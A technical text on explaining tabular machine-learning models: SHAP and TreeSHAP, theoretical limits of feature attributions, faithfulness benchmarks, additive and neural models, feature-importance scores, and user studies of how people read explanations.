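In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP applies this rule to a prediction by treating the features as players and the difference between the prediction and the model's average output as the proceeds. The calculation starts with no features known, reveals the row's values one at a time, and records how each one changes the expected output. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing its value, taken over all possible orders.

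For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known and 80 when both are.

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

The two values add up to 60, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. For M features, the general formula is

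φi = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and colleagues recommend SHAP because it is the only way of dividing a prediction among features that has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. They also showed Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, which supports SHAP as a description of how people share credit for an AND, though the study tested only this one tree.

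### How TreeSHAP works

To calculate v(S) for a tree, the algorithm follows the row down from the root. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch that matches the row's value. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows at that split. The expected output is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

Repeating this for every subset of the M features takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exactly the same values in time proportional to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. It can handle each tree separately because a feature's SHAP value for a sum of trees is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees.

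Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a row reaches that leaf, and a path contains at most D of them. TreeSHAP therefore walks down each path once and keeps a separate running total for each possible number of known features, because the Shapley formula gives different weights to sets of different sizes. At each leaf, it computes the effect of removing each feature on the path. There are up to D features to remove and each removal takes up to D steps, which gives the D² factor.

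With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, T·L·D² is about 100 million, while T·L·2^M is about 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues report a time of 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model of this size.

### Two ways to hide a feature

The version of TreeSHAP just described is called path-dependent because it uses the number of training rows in each branch to approximate the average output among rows that share the known values. The interventional version instead fills in the hidden features with values from other rows, even if those values are unlikely to occur together with the known ones.

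The choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a tree first tests whether a patient smokes, then tests for a cough in both branches, and outputs 1 for a cough and 0 otherwise. Smoking has no effect on the output. A random forest can grow a tree like this, because it considers only some of the features at each split. Suppose also that half of the patients smoke, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a cough. For a smoker with a cough, the results are:

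| | Smoking | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0.5 |

In the path-dependent calculation, learning that the patient smokes raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, although changing the answer for smoking would never change the prediction. Removing the useless split would leave the tree's predictions the same but reduce the path-dependent value for smoking to zero. The path-dependent version can therefore assign a nonzero value to a feature that the trees test without any effect on the output, though it always assigns zero to a feature that no tree tests.

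An exact conditional average would give smoking 0.2 for both trees, because it depends on the data and not on the splits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that conditional SHAP can give large values to completely irrelevant features.

Someone auditing a model for its use of race would therefore want the interventional version. But like permutation importance, it tests the model on rows that may be impossible. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers two features that are always equal. Changing the model's output for rows where they differ can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends reporting interventional TreeSHAP by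 default and discussing the conditional version when features have a meaningful structural relationship, such as when one column is a function of another.

### What one SHAP value leaves open

Many users take a positive SHAP value to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unreliable. In a model with a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average output. Two credit models that use only income could both give an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.5. The SHAP value is 0.1 in both, even if the score rises with income around $40,000 in one model and falls in the other. The applicant therefore can't tell from the SHAP value whether a higher income would raise the score.

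Their theorem extends this to any number of features, and to any method whose attributions add up to the prediction and treat additive models one feature at a time. If the family of possible models is rich enough, no test based on the attribution alone can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling two local behaviours apart. The family must include certain piecewise-linear functions, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover tree ensembles, but the income example works equally well with step functions.

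Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP on neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used it to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost every case, these judgments were about as accurate as random guessing. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better.

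SHAP values correctly divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the theorem does not show otherwise. The mistake is to use them to infer what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility rules had no effect on the survival measure.

They recommend answering such a question by changing the feature and running the model again. This is particularly easy with trees because, when only one feature varies, the output can change only at that feature's split points. One run in each interval between those points therefore gives the complete answer for that row.

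Günther and colleagues study how much an explanation of one row reveals about the model's outputs on other rows. They call an explanation informative if the models that could have produced it are less able to fit random labels than the full set of possible models. For single trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values are never informative, because they depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained row. A deep enough tree can match all of these and still give any outputs at a sample of other points. SHAP values are informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, but this proof covers a single tree, not a sum of hundreds.

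*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes publishing SHAP values on a card that also states a region around the explained row and a limit on how much each value can change within it. Because the values add up to the prediction minus a constant, the limits also restrict the prediction. If a loan applicant's score is 0.8 and the limits add up to 0.1, everyone in the region has a score between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper proves that such a card is informative for trees of any depth. The developer still has to establish that the limits hold.

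### When SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) argues that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order of importance even when its values are calculated exactly. Its example has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The zeros in x2, x3 and x4 guarantee that output whatever x1 is, so the paper calls x1 irrelevant. Yet x1 has a SHAP value of 0.17, larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each other feature.

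They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one in at least one row. Each function has 16 rows, and this misranking occurred in 10% of all rows, while an irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16% of all rows. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

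These results show that SHAP is a poor guide to which values are enough to guarantee a prediction, but not that it is wrong about what it measures. In the example, learning that x1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when x1 is 1. The feature matters to the model but is unnecessary once the other three values are known, so Marques-Silva and Huang regard it as unimportant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other scores based on the Shapley value that could respect their definition. A fast general method for computing them is unlikely, because deciding whether a feature is relevant in this sense is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier.

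### Benchmarks of faithfulness

Recent benchmarks measure faithfulness, which is whether the features with high attributions are the ones that change the prediction most when altered or removed. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP, LIME and feature ablation to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 datasets, and grouped the models by predictive performance. On rows that all three models classified correctly, the average faithfulness in these groups ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 for SHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change, scored between 0.81 and 0.94.

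Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that ablation does well partly because the test works almost the same way as the method. A second measure, which removes features in order of importance, hardly distinguished the three methods. The study also used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered rows. It used 200 of these rows, for datasets with 93 features on average. Kernel SHAP's explanations changed more than LIME's after small changes to a row, but some of that may be sampling noise, which TreeSHAP doesn't have.

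Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on the dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 on California house prices but only 0.29 on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. LIME scored 0.71 on house prices and 0.31 on wine quality.

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), XGBoost's fidelity score was 0.62 whether the test removed the top three features or the top 82. The model may have relied almost entirely on the first three, or the test may have been unable to detect the effect of removing more. SHAP and LIME had almost the same scores, so the test gives no reason to prefer either for that model. The benchmarks show that SHAP does better than chance, but none establishes how far to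 trust it on a new dataset.

Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all rows gives each feature a global importance score, but the features with the highest scores may not be the relevant ones. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) trained XGBoost on synthetic data with six relevant features. The model's AUC was 1.0, yet the six features with the highest average SHAP values were rarely the six relevant ones. Two other scores based on Shapley values usually identified the relevant features when the smaller class had enough rows, but not when it had half as many.

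### Tree ensembles that people can read directly

Some boosted ensembles don't need any of these methods. If every tree has a depth of one, each tree tests a single feature, so the ensemble is exactly an additive model, like the EBM. Chang and colleagues included XGBoost models of this kind in their comparison.

Konstantinov and Utkin (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, also build an additive model from trees of depth one. They train a separate boosted ensemble for each feature and give each ensemble a weight. To their surprise, these trees, with randomly placed splits, gave better results than deep ones.

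A boosted ensemble of depth-two trees is a GA2M, even though a single tree can test three features. Suppose a tree tests age first, then temperature for younger patients and blood pressure for older ones. Its output is the sum of a function of age and temperature, which is zero for older patients, and a function of age and blood pressure, which is zero for younger patients. Each function can be drawn as a heatmap. Adding up the functions of the same two features across all the trees gives one surface per pair, and purification can then separate the single-feature curves from the surfaces.

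Ordinary boosting doesn't limit how many feature pairs the trees use, so the model may have too many heatmaps to read. A tree of depth three can combine three features in a way that no set of heatmaps shows. Pereira and colleagues allowed XGBoost depths of two to four. When tuning chose a depth of two, the model was a GA2M, but they explained it as if it were a black box.

### SHAP values of an additive model

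For an additive model, interventional SHAP gives back the model's own curves. Revealing feature i replaces the average of its curve with the curve's value for this row. Because the features' contributions simply add up, the change is the same in every order, so

φi(x) = fi(xi) − E[fi(Xi)]

In an additive model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its centred shape function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds however strongly the features depend on one another. Conditional SHAP gives the same values if the features are independent, but not in general. They also computed Kernel SHAP estimates for an additive model from the InterpretML package, and the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its jumps.

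For a classifier, this equality holds on the logit scale but generally not for SHAP values of the probability.

SHAP divides each interaction in a model equally among the features involved. For a patient with both symptoms, purifying Model A would give a main effect of 20 for each symptom and a joint effect of 20 for the pair. SHAP adds half of the joint effect to each main effect, so each symptom gets a SHAP value of 30. A plot of SHAP values against age therefore shows a single curve for an additive model, but a scattered band for a model in which age interacts with other features. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that you can't tell from the SHAP values for one row whether they came from main effects or interactions. A feature can even get a SHAP value of zero because its interactions cancel out.

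SHAP therefore adds nothing to a NAM's graphs and has the same ambiguities. For the model 3x1 − 2x2, where x1 and x2 are identical columns, SHAP gives the centred versions of 3x1 and −2x2, although x1 alone would fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a similar point about rankings of correlated features, and stresses that SHAP computes the values correctly for each model.

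### What the neural version adds

A NAM is readable in the same way as a boosted ensemble of depth-one trees, since both produce one curve per feature. The NAM's curves may be smoother, but they are no more exact and no closer to causal effects, and they are also affected by concurvity.

The advantages of a NAM over trees are in training. It has useful gradients, so it is the simpler choice when other parts of a network have to learn at the same time. This is why Agarwal and colleagues could train NAMs inside their model of Covid-19 treatments. A tree's output is flat between split points and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary backpropagation cannot use it. Trees can still be combined with other models. Boosting can fit them to the gradient of a larger model's loss, and Konstantinov and Utkin suggest using their trees for some features and neural networks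 for others. NODE-GAM's softened trees also train by gradient descent.

Multitask training is the other advantage, though the clearest evidence for it comes from synthetic tasks designed to share curves. Neither advantage applies to a single table with one label.

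## What global feature-usage scores can and cannot show

A feature-usage score is a single number for how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. Gain, permutation importance and average SHAP values are all scores of this kind, and all are plotted as bar charts with one bar per feature. Similar charts are available for neural models for tables.

### Four scores from neural models

In an additive model, a score only has to measure how much a feature's curve varies from row to row. Agarwal and colleagues suggested the mean absolute deviation for NAMs, as Zhang and colleagues report:

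(1/N) · Σ |fi(xi) − average of fi|

The sum runs over the N training rows. GAMI-Net uses the variance:

(1/(N−1)) · Σ fi(xi)²

GAMI-Net centres its curves, so there is no average to subtract. Both scores depend on the data rows as well as the curve. For example, the same model's steep age curve scores high in a general hospital and low on a ward where everybody is over 80.

If each feature's score is the variance of its curve and the features are independent, the scores add up to the variance of the model's output, so each score is a share of the total. This doesn't hold when features are correlated. In the model 3x1 − 2x2, where x1 and x2 are identical columns with a variance of 1, the scores are 9 and 4, but the output has a variance of only 1.

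TabNet's score is the sum of its aggregate masks over all rows. Each row's mask adds up to 1, so a row with a logit of 0.1 counts as much as a row with a logit of 5. The score therefore measures how often and how heavily the masks select a feature, not how much the feature changes the output.

Gorishniy and colleagues define a feature score for their FT-Transformer. This network turns each feature into a list of numbers and mixes the lists in several attention layers. An extra list, the classification token, collects information from the features, and the network predicts from the token's final state. A feature's score is the attention weight from this token to the feature, averaged over attention heads, layers and rows. These weights refer to the features themselves only in the first layer. By the third layer, the list for age may also carry information about income, so a high weight on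 it could reflect either. TabNet avoids this problem because its masks multiply the original columns.

### Three readings of one bar

Readers may draw three conclusions from a high feature-usage score: that the model's output varies a lot with the feature, that the feature would help any model predict, and that it causes the outcome. These conclusions need different evidence. Examining the trained model can show how its output varies with the feature. Finding out whether the feature helps prediction in general requires training other models with and without it. Finding out whether it causes the outcome requires an experiment, or enough knowledge of how the data arose to replace one.

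Earlier examples show that one of these conclusions can hold when another does not. Asthma influenced the pneumonia model and helped it predict, but asthma did not protect patients. A deep tree that memorises patients' record numbers depends heavily on a column that does not help any model predict outcomes for new patients. The LA-NAM gave bicarbonate a flat curve and therefore a score near zero, although bicarbonate could help a model that lacked the anion gap.

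Zhang and colleagues cite a proposal by Fisher and colleagues to assess a feature's general usefulness by measuring its importance across the whole Rashomon set of near-optimal models. If the lowest score in that set is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. If the scores range widely, some good models use it heavily and others hardly at all. A bar chart of one model's scores can't show which is the case.

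### A rare feature and a common one

Even a model's own reliance on a feature has no single measure. Suppose an additive classifier uses two yes-or-no features. One is present in 1% of rows and adds 3 logits. The other is present in half the rows and adds 0.12 logits.

| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows with the feature | 1% | 50% |
| Logits added when present | 3 | 0.12 |
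| Effect on a probability of 10% | rises to 69% | rises to 11% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Variance | 0.089 | 0.0036 |

For a feature that is present in a share p of the rows and adds b logits, the mean absolute deviation is 2p(1−p)·|b| and the variance is p(1−p)·b². The rare feature has the same mean absolute deviation as the common one, but 25 times the variance. Both calculations are correct, but squaring gives more weight to large contributions. Which score to use therefore depends on how much a few large effects should count against many small ones.

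Neither number shows that the rare feature strongly affects the few applicants who have it. Among 10,000 loan applicants, it would raise the odds of default twentyfold for 100 people, while the common feature would barely change the odds for anyone. Either pattern could produce a bar of 0.059. The curves would show the difference, since the rare feature's curve rises by 3 and the common feature's by 0.12.

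Tree ensembles have the same ambiguity. In an additive model, the average absolute interventional SHAP value equals the mean absolute deviation. Gain under squared error behaves more like the variance, because it adds up reductions in variance. Charts of gain and average absolute SHAP values can therefore disagree about a rare feature even when both are correct.

TabNet's masks could select the rare feature in every row, since its absence is also information, or only in the 1% of rows where it is present. Both patterns could produce the same predictions because the initial block receives every feature, but the rare feature's score would be up to 100 times higher if the masks selected it in every row.

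### Odour and the mushrooms

Arık and Pfister support TabNet's scores with results from a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. TabNet classified every test case correctly and gave odour 43% of the total importance. In an earlier study by other researchers, LIME and two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, had given it less than 30%. Arık and Pfister argue that odour should score highly because a model that uses only odour can exceed 98.5% accuracy.

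That accuracy shows that odour alone is enough for a good prediction, but a network with access to all the columns doesn't have to rely on it. If other columns together carry the same information, a network could classify the mushrooms from those, and a low score for odour would be correct. The lower scores may also have been right for the networks they described. If the scores were judged only by how well odour predicts the class, even 43% would look far too low.

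TabNet's design also affects the figure. The mushroom model had three decision steps and a γ of 1.5, so if one step gives all its weight to odour, the prior halves odour's score in the next step. When scores are positive, this pushes later masks towards other features, however informative odour is.

A better test would be to apply every method to one trained TabNet, then shuffle the odour values among the test rows and count how many predictions change. Shuffling might create combinations of features that no real mushroom has, but it would test the model's reliance on odour.

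### Rankings on the Adult data

The other evidence comes from the Adult data, for which Arık and Pfister list the ranks that TabNet, SHAP, XGBoost and an explanation package called Skater give to 12 features. They call TabNet's ranking consistent with the well-known methods. They report no measure of agreement, but their published ranks are enough to calculate Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical orders and average 0 for unrelated ones.

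| Pair of rankings | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| TabNet and Skater | 0.81 |
| TabNet and XGBoost | 0.71 |
| TabNet and SHAP | 0.64 |
| SHAP and XGBoost | 0.48 |

TabNet's ranking clearly agrees with the others more than chance would explain, and it agrees with SHAP and with XGBoost more than those two agree with each other, so the claim holds in that sense. But the other rankings differ too much to serve as a standard, because almost any sensible ranking would be consistent with one of them.

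TabNet and SHAP differ most on marital status, which SHAP ranks 2nd and TabNet 9th. Without this feature, their correlation rises from 0.64 to 0.78. The Adult data also have a relationship column, with values such as husband, wife and unmarried, which repeats much of the information in marital status. SHAP ranks that column 4th and TabNet 5th. The models may use the two columns differently, or the two methods may divide the credit differently within similar models. Comparing one model's masks with another model's SHAP values can't distinguish between these explanations.

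The paper's summary also somewhat overstates how well the methods agree. It lists capital gain and capital loss among the features that the methods commonly rank highest, but SHAP and Skater both rank capital loss 9th out of 12.

Another figure shows that TabNet's internal representations clearly separate people by age group, which Arık and Pfister connect with age's first place in the ranking. This evidence at least comes from the same network. However, marital status and working hours also vary with age, so a network that used those instead could also separate the age groups to some extent.

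### Attention compared with shuffling

Gorishniy and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They ranked each dataset's features by the FT-Transformer's averaged attention and by the same model's permutation importance, then calculated the rank correlation. For comparison, they also used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual row.

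On California house prices, the correlation with the permutation ranking was 0.81 for attention and 0.84 for Integrated Gradients, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08 over five runs. The researchers conclude from eight datasets that averaged attention gives reasonable scores and performs about as well as Integrated Gradients. They recommend averaged attention mainly because it needs only one pass through the network per row, while permutation importance needs one pass per feature plus one more.

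A correlation of 0.81 supports a rough ranking but not an exact one. With eight features, swapping the 1st with the 3rd and the 6th with the 8th gives this correlation, so someone looking for the most important feature could get the wrong answer.

Permutation importance is an imperfect reference because the house-price data contain strongly related columns, such as bedrooms and households. The researchers also computed all the scores on the training rows, where a feature that the network used only to memorise labels would look important. The result therefore shows that attention roughly tracks how this network responds to shuffled inputs, not which features would help on new districts.

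### Tests with known answers

On synthetic data, researchers decide which features matter, so they can check whether a method ranks them highly. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods this way in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, using tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 features. For methods that explain an ordinary network after training, they averaged the absolute scores of individual rows to get one score per feature. Other methods learn to select features during training. The study included neither TabNet nor NAMs.

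In each dataset, the label depended on only a few features. In the first, rows were positive if two features placed them on a ring in the plane. In the second, rows were positive if exactly one of two features exceeded 0.5 (XOR). The third combined these two rules, and the fourth also added a noisy sum of two more features. The last came from a simulated causal graph in which seven features caused the label and many others only correlated with it.

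The table shows the average share of relevant features that each method ranked in its top k, where k is the number of relevant features. For the causal graph, only the seven causes count as relevant. The bottom row gives the share expected from guessing, calculated from the sizes of the data tables.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
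| Random forest, impurity score | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% | 21% |
| Random forest, TreeSHAP | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% | 29% |
| LassoNet (neural) | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% | 14% |
| CancelOut, sigmoid version (neural) | 21% | 67% | 36% | 59% | 17% |
| Integrated Gradients (neural) | 24% | 53% | 35% | 55% | 14% |
| Concrete Autoencoder (neural) | 20% | 23% | 19% | 26% | 2% |
| Guessing | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% | – |

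Random forests beat every neural method on every dataset except XOR. The impurity score, which works like gain, did better than TreeSHAP on three of the five datasets, although both were applied to random forests. CancelOut is the closest of these methods to a feature mask because it learns one weight per feature for the whole dataset. It did hardly better than guessing on the ring dataset.

Passemiers and colleagues attribute the exception to how trees grow. On the ring, each relevant feature is somewhat related to the label on its own, so splitting on it makes the groups purer. On XOR, splitting on either feature leaves half the rows positive on both sides, so the split scores no better than one on a useless feature. A neural network changes all its weights together and can find the pair, though most methods did much worse with 128 or more features.

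This benchmark doesn't show that the neural scores misdescribed their networks. With more than 32 features, every neural model predicted ring membership at close to chance, so the networks were making little use of the relevant features. If a network has learned from noise, an accurate usage score will rank noise features highly. The researchers make this point, and say that feature selection and model quality depend on each other.

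No method was good at identifying causes. TreeSHAP performed best on the causal graph, but on average only two of its top seven features were causes.

### What later tests have found

Two later experiments support the idea that a score can find relevant features only if the model has learned to use them. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) studied a network that had learned XOR almost perfectly from 500 rows with 50 features. Every method compared, including Integrated Gradients, ranked the two relevant features highest in all 11 cross-validation folds.

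In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) found that the attention weights of their network, sTabNet, separated informative from useless features better than XGBoost's own importance scores or SHAP values did. They conclude that attention weights measure importance better. But the SHAP values described XGBoost, whose accuracy fell faster than sTabNet's as the classes became harder to separate, and the researchers note that the SHAP values followed that accuracy. The comparison is good evidence that sTabNet learned these synthetic tasks better, but showing that attention explains a model better than SHAP would require SHAP values for sTabNet itself.

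Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, tables with two informative features and up to 510 random ones. The informative features always received the most attention. In a table with eight features, SHAP values for the same model agreed with the attention, including on which of the two informative features ranked first. However, the attention pattern changed from layer to layer, so an average over all layers mixes different patterns. In an early layer, attention concentrated on the label. In the middle layers, it first spread over the features and then concentrated on the informative pair, where it stayed in the last layer.

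Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, trained TabPFN further on wide synthetic tables so that it could handle tens of thousands of features, as in gene studies. They found that the model's averaged attention identified known predictive features about as well as a random forest's importance scores. *TabOmics* (2026) introduced a small foundation model for the same kind of data and tested both models on tables with 50 training rows and three, five or seven informative features. The measure was the chance that an informative feature scored higher than a useless one.

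| | 200 features | 30,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| TabOmics attention | 0.83 | between 0.83 and 0.86 |
| TabPFN-Wide attention | 0.88 | within 0.02 of TabOmics |
| Random forest importance | 0.73 | 0.53 |

On these tables, the neural scores beat the random forest by a wide margin, the reverse of the 2023 result. Unlike the 2023 networks, these models had learned from millions of synthetic tables before seeing the 50 rows. However, the test tables contained no redundant features, which makes their features easier to rank than those in real gene data.

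With 30,000 features in the same experiment, TabPFN-Wide's attention still favoured the informative ones, but its predictions were no better than chance (AUC 0.48). High attention on the right features therefore doesn't show that a model uses them to predict well.

Attention scores are harder to judge on real data. Kolberg and colleagues searched the medical literature for the ten genes with the highest attention scores in each of four cancer datasets. For breast cancer, nine of the ten had a direct connection with the disease, but for low-grade glioma only one did. They advise caution with attention scores on realistic biomedical data and warn that correlated genes may be predictive without being causal.

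*TabOmics* instead measured how well logistic regression predicts from the top-ranked genes. Averaged over eight tasks, the AUC was 0.955 with the model's top 50 genes, 0.949 with a random forest's top 50, and 0.953 with all the genes (at least 12,000 per task). The model's ranking was clearly useful, but 500 genes picked at random reached 0.945. So many genes carry information about the cancer subtype that a gene left out of the top 50 may still help predict it.

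On the breast cancer tasks, between four and five of the top ten genes belonged to a set of 50 genes used to define the subtypes, compared with almost none expected by chance. The paper acknowledges that this overlap confirms how the labels were made and is not an independent biological finding.

The lists also changed with the training data. The top 100 genes from two folds had about 50 in common for TabOmics and about 25 for the random forest. Ranking each gene separately by how much its average differs between classes gave more stable lists, with about 75 in common, but predictions using 50 genes were less accurate. On a spam dataset with 3,000 word counts, Suwa and colleagues found that every method they compared kept between 55 and 65 of its top 100 words from one fold to another.

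The XOR experiment shows why the choice of stability measure matters. The two relevant features ranked highest every time, but the correlation between full rankings was close to zero because the order of the 48 irrelevant features was random. A low correlation can therefore be harmless, and checking where the rankings differ shows whether the changes affect the top features or only those that hardly matter.

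### What a score is good for

Usage scores are reasonable for screening features. An analyst with 20,000 columns can rank them, keep 50, train a new model and compare its accuracy on fresh data. The final comparison tests the selection, so it doesn't matter much whether the scores described the original model exactly. Screening is risky when features matter only in combination, as the random forest results on XOR showed.

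Scores can also reveal a suspicious input, such as the field of database names in the prostate cancer study. A record number or date with a high score is worth checking too. Finding no such input is weaker evidence that there is no leak, since a leak can be spread over several columns with modest scores.

Feature-usage scores can also help compare versions of one model. If a bank retrains its model every month and one feature's score doubles, something has probably changed in the data or the model. But the bank first has to know how much the scores vary when it retrains on the same data with a different random seed. It should also compute the scores on the same rows each time, because a different mix of applicants can change a score even if the feature's learned curve stays the same.

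None of the four scores shows the direction of an effect. Turning a NAM's curve upside down leaves its mean absolute deviation and variance unchanged, and masks and attention weights have no sign. The scores also don't show interactions. In a purified GA2M that has learned XOR, both single-feature curves are flat, so both features score zero. TabNet could give both features a high weight, but its chart would look the same if each feature had a separate effect.

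Because the scores are averages, they can also hide effects on small groups. Race is 11th or 12th out of 12 in all four rankings of the Adult features, but it could still have a large effect for the racial category "Other", which makes up less than 1% of the data. In an additive model, a yes-or-no feature that is present in one row out of 2,000 and adds 3 logits has a mean absolute deviation of 0.003, which a chart with two decimal places would show as 0.00.

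A low score is weak evidence that a model ignores a sensitive feature. If a NAM's score for race is exactly zero, its curve has the same height at every race value in the rows used to calculate the score, so race has no direct effect on those predictions. For TabNet, even a score of exactly zero doesn't rule out a direct effect, because race can still influence the masks. An auditor who changes the recorded race and reruns the model should report the largest changes in prediction for each group as well as the average.

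## Whether people and formal methods can make use of the models

A NAM's graphs can describe its predictions exactly, but people can still misread them. Only experiments with readers can show how often this happens. A program can also check a model and give guarantees that nobody could get by looking at its graphs.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company an altered version of the Adult income data and watched them explore it. Six used an EBM's graphs, and five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model with nearly the same accuracy. Two of the researchers, Nori and Caruana, had helped develop the EBM.

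One planted fault resembled the filled-in PF ratios in the intensive-care data. For a tenth of the people earning over $50,000, the researchers replaced the recorded age with the average, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another participant, looking at the EBM's graph, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed a problem with two columns that held the same information about education, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names.

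On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Most of their successes came from two general questions, one of which was whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. Participants noticed the four faults in the columns themselves in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

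A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same models. Those with the EBM's graphs answered questions about them more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those with SHAP plots. But across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately say what the vertical axis of a feature's graph measured, by a strict standard that didn't count repeating the axis title as accurate. Another 7.5% gave a partial answer, and nearly half misunderstood the axis, often taking the score for the label or the model's prediction.

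About half the participants saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, especially if they used the EBM's graphs. But their ratings of whether it was ready for use didn't differ significantly from the others', and about two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably. People with more experience and those who read the plots more accurately were more cautious.

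### Following a clear model into a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula, with either two or eight features, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

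People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so the model was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

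This was probably because the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Warning people about unusual rows may therefore help them more than showing them how the model works.

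These experiments showed linear formulas to members of the public, so they don't directly test shape functions. A curve contains more information than a coefficient, so there is little reason to expect it to distract people less. The participants were also pricing one apartment after another, whereas the researchers who studied the pneumonia model had time to look for faults before anyone used it. A formula that hinders people pricing apartments could still help researchers find a model's faults.

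### Clinicians and other readers

Studies with clinicians often record their opinions of explanations instead of testing whether they understand them. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors each reviewed three cases and rated global SHAP plots highest of four kinds of explanation, at 4.5 out of 5. In another kind, doctors read, for example, that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower a patient's risk by 15%. A doctor could easily take this as a prediction about treatment, which a model fitted to patient records can't justify by itself, and ratings wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

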